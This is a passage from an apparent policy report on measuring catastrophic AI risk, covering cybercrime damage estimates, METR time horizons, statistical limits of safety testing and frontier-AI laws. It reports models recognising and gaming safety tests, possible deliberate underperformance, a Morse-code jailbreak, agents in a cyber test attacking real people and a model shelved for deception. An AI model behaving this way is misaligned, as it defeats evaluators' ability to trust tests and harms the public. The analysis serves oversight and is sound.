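Finally, analysts can include only the scenarios they think of, so their total may be only a lower bound. To address this, *Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters while insurance specialists independently estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024, at the request of a government programme, they estimated their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material at a named street corner in Atlanta. But the quoted questions covered only the losses, not the chance of such an attack, and writing more stories cannot show how many possible disasters have been missed.

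### Ranking, comparison and legal limits

The numbers are already useful for ranking safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different estimates of total damage and still both show that one safeguard prevents more of it than another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took the same view in 1979, when it stopped relying on the Reactor Safety Study's overall estimate but let its staff keep ranking accidents. But the ranking has to come from separate evidence. Anterola and colleagues warn that phishing and fraud make up a large share of their total because of how they divided the $500 billion, so their paper does not prove that phishing matters more than ransomware.

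Comparisons of risk are sound only when the risks were measured by the same procedure. Analysts can compare two AI models on the same simulated attack, or the same model with open and restricted access. Comparing AI with aircraft or reactors is much less reliable, because an airline's accident rate is based partly on actual flights. Cybercrime and biological weapons cannot yet be put on the same scale, because only the risk from cybercrime has been estimated numerically.

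A legal limit on expected harm is the most demanding use of these methods, and they cannot support one now. Suppose a law forbade the release of any AI model that would add more than $5 billion a year in ransomware damage. Mythos Preview would be illegal under the $12 billion estimate and legal under the $1.7 billion estimate, so the company could comply just by choosing the second way of estimating one probability. A limit should also allow for the worst plausible case, but risk models that leave out scenarios tend to give a lower bound.

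Regulators could use the estimates for a more modest legal purpose. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court required a finding of significant risk but said this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket." Under a law with a similar test, a regulator might well show that a model poses a significant cybercrime risk by presenting several estimates, stating which inputs are assumptions, and explaining why the cautious choices are reasonable. A court could not determine from the same evidence where the true figure lies between $1.7 billion and $32 billion. For biological weapons and loss of control, the regulator would have to make the case without a credible estimate of expected harm.

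## What can tests of AI models show?

A regulator without a credible estimate of expected harm has to rely mainly on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To test an ability such as hacking, evaluators write a set of tasks and decide in advance what counts as success. They give the model software for running commands and opening files, have it attempt each task several times, and count the successes. A program can check some results, such as whether the model found a hidden password, but experts have to grade others. To test a tendency, evaluators put the model in a situation where it could misbehave, such as a job in which it reads that a newer model will replace it, and count how often it misbehaves.

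A model that completes 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks in a test will add to the harm from hacking only if three conditions hold. The model must be able to do the same things outside the test. Criminals must succeed more often with the model than without it, or the model must carry out attacks that nobody asked for. Finally, the attacks must do damage despite the victims' defences. The test score is direct evidence only for the first condition, and it can be misleading even about that.

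### From a score to a claim about harm

*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, defines validity as how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test is repeatable if evaluators who run it again get the same result. The 2025 document found that AI tests generally lacked repeatability and often had weak validity. A model may score well because its training data included the answers, or it may do well on tidy test problems and badly on real ones. When evaluators test for an abstract trait such as deception, they may also count the wrong thing, since a false statement can be a lie or a mistake.

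Small changes to a test can alter the result. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time when only the formatting of the prompt changed. Results are also uncertain when a test is run only a few times. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs of the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, but in three of ten in the earlier test. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent, so chance alone could explain the difference.

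Running a test more times would not help if its tasks are unlike real work. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

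A score can also understate what a model can do, which is the more dangerous error for a regulator. Tegmark and colleagues mention an AI system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after its release, and evaluators who asked in plain English could have recorded a refusal every time. A failed test may show only that the evaluators did not find the right way to ask, whereas a success shows that the model has the ability, at least under test conditions. Tegmark and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful ability.

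Researchers can measure how much a model helps its users by running an uplift study, a randomised trial like those proposed for novice hackers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes its pilot study in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But everyone had an AI model, so the pilot measured the gain from using a better one, not the gain over working without AI.

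To assess the risk that an AI model will act on its own, evaluators need to know what it tends to do as well as what it can do. A model that could disable its own monitoring but never tries is much less dangerous than one that tries once a week. Even with good evidence on both, a regulator would need a model of expected harm to estimate the damage.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon, which expresses test results as the time a skilled person would need for the same work. A model has a two-hour time horizon if it succeeds on about half its attempts at tasks that take skilled people two hours.

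METR first calculated it from 170 tasks, mostly in software, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the average time of those who succeeded. Each model then tried each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each model, which can be written as

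p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t the time the task takes a person, h the model's time horizon and β a measure of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 1 and p is 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons at 80 percent reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.86. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the curve then gives these chances:

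| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model completes it |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80 percent |
| 2 hours | 50 percent |
| 10 hours | 20 percent |

If the model must succeed 99 times in 100, the curve gives a horizon of about 35 seconds. That figure is an extrapolation, because METR had too little data to measure even the 95 percent horizon with confidence.

Time horizons have grown very fast. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days over this period, or a little more than tripled each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026, which is tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on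 a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If all of METR's human times are twice as long as they should be, so is every horizon, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for several kinds of error in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

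METR's results also depend on whom it times. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. A repair that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. Doublings of the time horizon are also not equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

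### Why ability is getting harder to measure

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, few of the tasks are long enough to show where it would fail half the time. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person, and does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

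By November 2026, models usually matched or beat the people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so those people's results were no longer much use for measuring the models. Longer tasks partly solve this problem, but somebody has to write them and pay skilled people to spend days attempting them.

Much important work also has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. By METR's grading, models had nevertheless improved at this in a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's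 report, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A regulator who wants to know whether AI can take over AI research needs to know how well models do such work, because researchers have to choose which questions to pursue.

Even a perfect time horizon would measure ability, not risk, because it leaves out the attackers and the damage. If a company removes a model's safeguards, the time horizon can stay the same while the risk rises. A 50 percent success rate also matters more for some dangers than for others. A criminal who can try five times, with an independent 50 percent chance each time, has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But one whose first failure alerts the police needs a far more reliable model, and a model with a two-hour horizon might be that reliable only on tasks that take people a few minutes.

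### What a clean record proves

A developer may report that evaluators tried to make a model do something dangerous n times and never succeeded. If the model has a chance p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is so high that this chance falls below 5 percent, the clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, and evaluators can rule that value of p out with 95 percent confidence. The limit of what they can rule out is the value at which

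(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, the same rule as for reactors and drug trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure increases the number of tests needed for the same p by more than 50%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
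| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Unlike reactor engineers, AI evaluators can copy the system they are testing and run thousands of trials at once. Running 3 million trials would cost $30,000 if each were a short question costing a cent, but $300 million if each were a simulated attack on a network costing $100. Evaluators also have to start again with the next model. Even a very low failure rate can be inadequate when a model is heavily used. A model that answers a billion requests a day and fails once in a million will fail 1,000 times a day.

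The larger difficulty is that test runs may not be independent. Suppose evaluators run 30 scenarios 100 times each and see no failure. If the model always fails in some types of scenario and never in others, the repeats add nothing, so the evaluators have 30 trials rather than 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10 percent rather than 0.1 percent. Failures in use can also have a common cause, as with a reactor's emergency pumps, because a situation that makes one copy of a model misbehave can do the same to thousands of copies at once.

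Attackers break the assumption deliberately, because they choose what to ask. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, evaluators who test requests at random will report almost no failures. An attacker who finds that request can use it every time and post it online. The Morse code weakness, for example, rarely came up in ordinary requests but worked reliably for anyone who knew about it.

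Finally, the trials must resemble the conditions in which the model could do harm. A catastrophe might require real access to a power grid, or many copies of a model working together for months, and evaluators cannot safely provide either. Even more limited realism has proved dangerous. In one cyber test, the AI Security Institute gave AI agents the internet access that a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they used it against real people. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most testing, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These changes were necessary, but tighter limits can also make a test less like a real attack.

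### Certifying a narrow system

Some AI systems have a job narrow enough for statistics to work much better. *Bounding the Black Box* uses the example of a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. Under its proposal, a regulator would first state the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions that the certificate covers, such as glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The developer would then test the system by sampling, in these steps:

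1. Take an image in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian, and make many copies with small random disturbances from the stated range.
2. For each copy, record how much confidence the system gives to the most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
4. Calculate from the curve how often the wrong answer would win.
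5. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the average plus the margin is below the regulator's limit. The tester does not need to look inside the system, so an independent laboratory could repeat the whole procedure. Using the bell curve, the tester can estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample.

The regulator could also divide the allowed failure rate among the conditions, according to how often each occurs. Suppose there is glare in a tenth of driving hours and the system fails once in a million hours of glare. That adds one failure in 10 million driving hours. The proposal's limit, taken from aviation, is one failure in a billion hours, so failures in glare alone would exceed it a hundredfold.

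That limit is too ambitious for the method. The proposal calculates the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that makes almost no assumptions about the data. To keep the margin below δ with 99 percent confidence, the number of images must be at least

n = ln(100) / (2δ²)

For a δ of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take more than 70 years to test at a billion images a second. For a δ of one in 1,000, n is 2.3 million, which a developer could manage. The method's checks also involved common failures. In a test on a language model with random typing errors, the method estimated a robustness of 94.44 percent when the true figure was 94.61. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when failures are this common, but it is more than a million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion. The braking example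 is a proof of concept, and nobody has yet certified a real car this way.

With a more modest limit, the method suits systems that do one defined task, face random disturbances and work in conditions that a regulator can describe. It deliberately excludes hostile attacks, and the certificate no longer holds once conditions leave the stated range. Nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose chatbot, and some of those people are attackers. In the typing-error tests, the language model's scores often failed the bell-curve check, which the method requires for a formal guarantee. The method could therefore certify part of a self-driving car, but it is of little use for assessing the risks of biological weapons or loss of control.

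### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often recognize a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Clues such as unrealistic data or odd responses from a simulated tool can reveal a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

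Suppose evaluators run 3,000 independent trials of this kind without a failure, and the model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of the trials, only the other 120 show how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use is then 3/120, or 2.5 percent, instead of 0.1 percent. If it suspects a test in every trial, the results set no upper bound on that rate.

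This is the worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, and a model that also suspects tests during ordinary work might behave equally well in both. Evaluators can check for a difference by comparing trials where the model voiced suspicion with trials where it did not. But when the model voices suspicion in 96 percent of trials, few trials without it are left to compare, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

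A model's ability to recognise tests weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the ability to do so whether or not it recognised the simulation. If it fails, it may have held back, and if it behaves well, it may have done so only because it recognised the test. Regulators can therefore still use tests to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they now have less reason to accept a good result as proof of safety.

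More realistic tests would help, within the limits the AI Security Institute found. Developers can also watch what models do in real work. OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them, and it has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Monitoring produces evidence from ordinary conditions, though evidence of a rare failure may come only after the harm. It also requires developers to follow what a model is doing, typically by having a second AI model read its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute has found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

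## What do AI laws and company policies use instead of a risk number?

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have written AI safety laws without a reliable test of whether a model is safe. The laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The European Union asks for more detail and can test models itself. None of these laws sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be.

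### The three state laws

The state laws apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of models that the company uses only internally.

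When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, a company chooses its own thresholds but must follow the framework it publishes. A large developer that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

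New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill in 2025, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In 2026 the legislature replaced it with a text close to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, no longer contains the prohibition. A ban on unreasonable risk would have given the state a reason to stop a release, but without a figure for acceptable risk, companies would have had to guess what a court would find unreasonable.

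Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the main differences:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 |
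| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, a company has 24 hours to tell the authorities about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

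### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The three laws define a catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

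Only "foreseeable and material" refers to the likelihood of the harm, and the laws define neither word. Suppose one model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people, and another has a one in ten chance of helping someone kill 60. The expected deaths are ten a year for the first and six for the second. Both possible attacks are large enough to count, but the laws do not settle whether a chance of one in 1,000 is material. They do not forbid releasing either model, and a company complies if it assesses the risk, publishes an honest summary and follows its framework.

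The threshold of 50 casualties looks like a political choice. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the original New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, required 100 or more. Legislators in both states halved the number but kept the billion-dollar threshold.

Defining the harm by single incidents also leaves out risks that a measure of expected harm would include. The $12 billion a year of added ransomware damage that Anterola and colleagues estimated comes from 3,000 successful attacks, each doing far less than $1 billion of damage. Even a $2 billion attack might not qualify if a criminal gang used a model as an assistant, because the company could argue that humans had directed the attack and that no listed type of incident had occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now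 before Congress, would close this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list.

The limit of 10^26 operations is easier to defend as a convenient way of deciding whom the law covers, because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might also pose catastrophic risks one day, and that it might then need another law.

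### What an Illinois auditor can check

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes the report with redactions.

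Suppose a company promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model completes half of the company's hacking tasks, and a new model completes 45 percent. An auditor can check that the company ran the test and recorded the score honestly. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether the tasks were a sensible choice or whether the company should have set the threshold at 20 percent.

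The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, because the state requires disclosure and leaves others to judge what the company discloses. The comparison shows a weakness in this approach, since investors can act on a disclosure by declining to invest, but reading an alarming report about a model's biological abilities doesn't let anyone opt out of a pandemic. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it instead with the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reports. But SB 315 holds each AI company to its own plan, while car makers have to meet a braking standard that a regulator wrote. Even the technology-based standards for toxic air pollution held each plant to what the cleanest plants in its industry achieved.

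### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, a quantity missing from the state laws. But its duties for the most powerful models depend on the amount of computing used to train them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

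A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. The Code's chapter on safety covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and asks a company to assess each in three steps:

1. *Risk modelling.* The company describes how its model could lead to the harm, using methods at least as good as the state of the art.
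2. *Risk estimation.* It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
3. *Risk acceptance.* It sets measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains why the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests or safeguards that might fail.

A company that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead.

The Code therefore requires companies to estimate probability, but not necessarily as a number. A company may give a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage, or it may write that a harm is unlikely and its impact high. The survey of NATO officers showed that readers can interpret "unlikely" very differently. The tiers must be measurable, but they measure what the model can do, so if the Code requires numbers anywhere, it requires them for capability. Each company chooses how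 much risk to accept.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to add safeguards. It can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

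Martino Lena's article, from early November, describes no case in which the Office had fined a company or restricted a model. It mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading companies. This would give the Office better access, but the Office would still judge companies largely by criteria the companies had written.

### Three companies and cyberattacks

The companies' criteria differ greatly even for a single danger. Anterola and colleagues compared the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on cyberattacks, as of July 2026.

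| Company and policy | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
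| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None |

OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, so the company can compare them with test results, but someone must decide what "reasonably" well defended means. For example, an evaluator applying OpenAI's wording to Mythos Preview's simulated attacks would have to judge whether the simulated network was defended as well as a real one.

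Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so it has the form of a risk measure. But estimates of that harm vary widely depending on the method, even for ransomware alone, and the company does not specify how many billions count as severe. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic described dangerous hacking abilities but admitted that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". The February 2026 version dropped the category two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although the company still tests for these abilities. Dropping a threshold that nobody could define has some merit, and a company can still hold back a dangerous model without one. But outsiders then have no published standard for judging the decision.

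Other companies' policies also vary. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review of 12 published policies, which found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

### The model OpenAI held back

Companies sometimes act on their own standards even when doing so hurts their business. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Reuters also reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

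OpenAI made this decision by comparing test results with a standard, and did not need to know the probability of a catastrophe. An engineer might likewise reject a leaking pump without calculating the chance of a meltdown. The episode is good evidence that a company's standard can restrain it, at least when the failure shows up in testing.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a model when it deploys the model, so a company that shelves a model never has to publish one. If staff use the model internally, the company confidentially sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Regulators writing later rules would probably learn more from a model that failed its alignment tests than from several that passed, but the law does not require the company to publish the failed test results if it shelves the model.

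OpenAI had treated an earlier weakness differently. According to Martino Lena, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment. Both decisions may have been right, but in each case the company decided which shortcomings were serious enough to stop a release.

### Trust but verify

The main defence of these laws is that they produce the evidence that critics say is missing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, develops this argument from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 is supposed to make it easier to avoid acting too early or too late. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices. In return, they disclose the evidence behind those practices, and public bodies check it. Legislators can then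 use that evidence to write better rules.

On this view, regulation can help create the measure of risk that it lacks at the start, as early limits on lead in petrol did. Ziosi and colleagues add that some risks that were once hypothetical have already been documented. In the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

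The argument depends on the right evidence reaching the state, but SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model copied itself to an outside server and engineers shut it down before it hurt anyone, the company would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived them in this way.

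Safety engineers learn a lot from near misses, because they are much more common than disasters. The FRONTIER Act would make companies report any theft of a model and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

The state's ability to check on companies is limited too. SB 53 gives officials no power to test a model and requires no audit. They can read what companies send and sue over false statements, except those made reasonably and in good faith. They can also hear from whistleblowers, but the law's new protections cover only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, though the public will get a yearly anonymized summary from January 2027. California therefore relies much more on trust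 than on verification at present. Illinois adds an audit of compliance, and only the EU can run its own tests.

These gaps are reasons to improve the reporting, since even a small chance of learning the true risk can justify a rule that imposes little burden. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step and call for stronger evaluation of models. They also disclose that one of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Few people know this field well, so a state that wants to check the companies will often hire from the same small group as they do.

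### Companies that write their own tests

The most common criticism of this system is that companies define the standards others will judge them by. Anterola and colleagues write that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on private tests that nobody else can repeat. If one company adopts a weaker threshold, its competitors come under pressure to do the same.

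Martino Lena gives an example of how much a small choice in scoring a test can matter. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses a task in a test of its abilities, evaluators cannot tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI made the most cautious assumption and counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, refuses 30 and fails the other 30. It scores 70 percent by OpenAI's method and 40 percent if evaluators count refusals as failures. If extra safeguards are required at 50 percent, the company must apply them under the first method but not the second.

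OpenAI chose the cautious way to count refusals and disclosed that choice. But the choice resembles a default assumption in chemical risk assessment, and another company could count refusals the other way and publish an equally precise score. Martino Lena complains that such decisions look like technical details, so outsiders do not realise that they involve judgements open to dispute.

A defender of the laws can reply that regulators have no better thresholds to offer. A time horizon of 12 hours written into a statute early in 2026 would have been out of date by the end of the year. A company can change its framework as the tests improve, and SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Martino Lena partly agrees, and calls it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards. She suggests that the AI Office publish a list of the points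 at which developers make such judgements, and that each company explain its choice at every point.

This reply justifies leaving the thresholds to companies for now, but it is less persuasive about the methods of measurement. A regulator could tell every company how to count refusals without knowing what score is dangerous, just as it could standardize how benzene in the air is measured without knowing how much is safe. Companies' scores would then at least be comparable. The 30-day rule is also a weak restraint, because a company that published a justification could remove a whole category of risk from its framework, as Anthropic did in its voluntary policy.

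### What evidence would stop a model?

None of the three state laws lets officials block a release because a model is too dangerous. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new models, according to Latham & Watkins. By autumn, two proposals for a binding federal law were circulating.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

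The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the judges would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The judges would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objects that the draft does not require them to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

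The word "imminent" may matter more than the missing probability. Suppose one model has a 60 percent chance of causing a cyberattack next week that would seriously injure 60 people, and another has a 1 percent chance each year of helping someone kill 100,000. The expected harm is 36 serious injuries from the first and 1,000 deaths a year from the second. A court could well block the first and allow the second, because nobody could show that the larger disaster was about to happen. A test of imminence has no sliding scale like Judge Wright's in the lead case. It suits biological weapons particularly badly, because the danger may build up for years while people learn to use a model. By then, a court order would do little if the developer had already let the public download the model.

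The draft does have a reasonable purpose. An official who could stop a product on a hunch could also do so to punish a company for its politics, and a court would make the official give reasons. Hashim himself attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience with a "capricious executive branch". But courts have already restrained regulators under less demanding rules. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court required a significant risk but not an imminent one.

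Under Anthropic's draft law, evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

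The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make it easier to block a model, in Hashim's view. Its standard for safety is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. In symbols, a model is acceptable if

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit over some period, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model is acceptable if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent.

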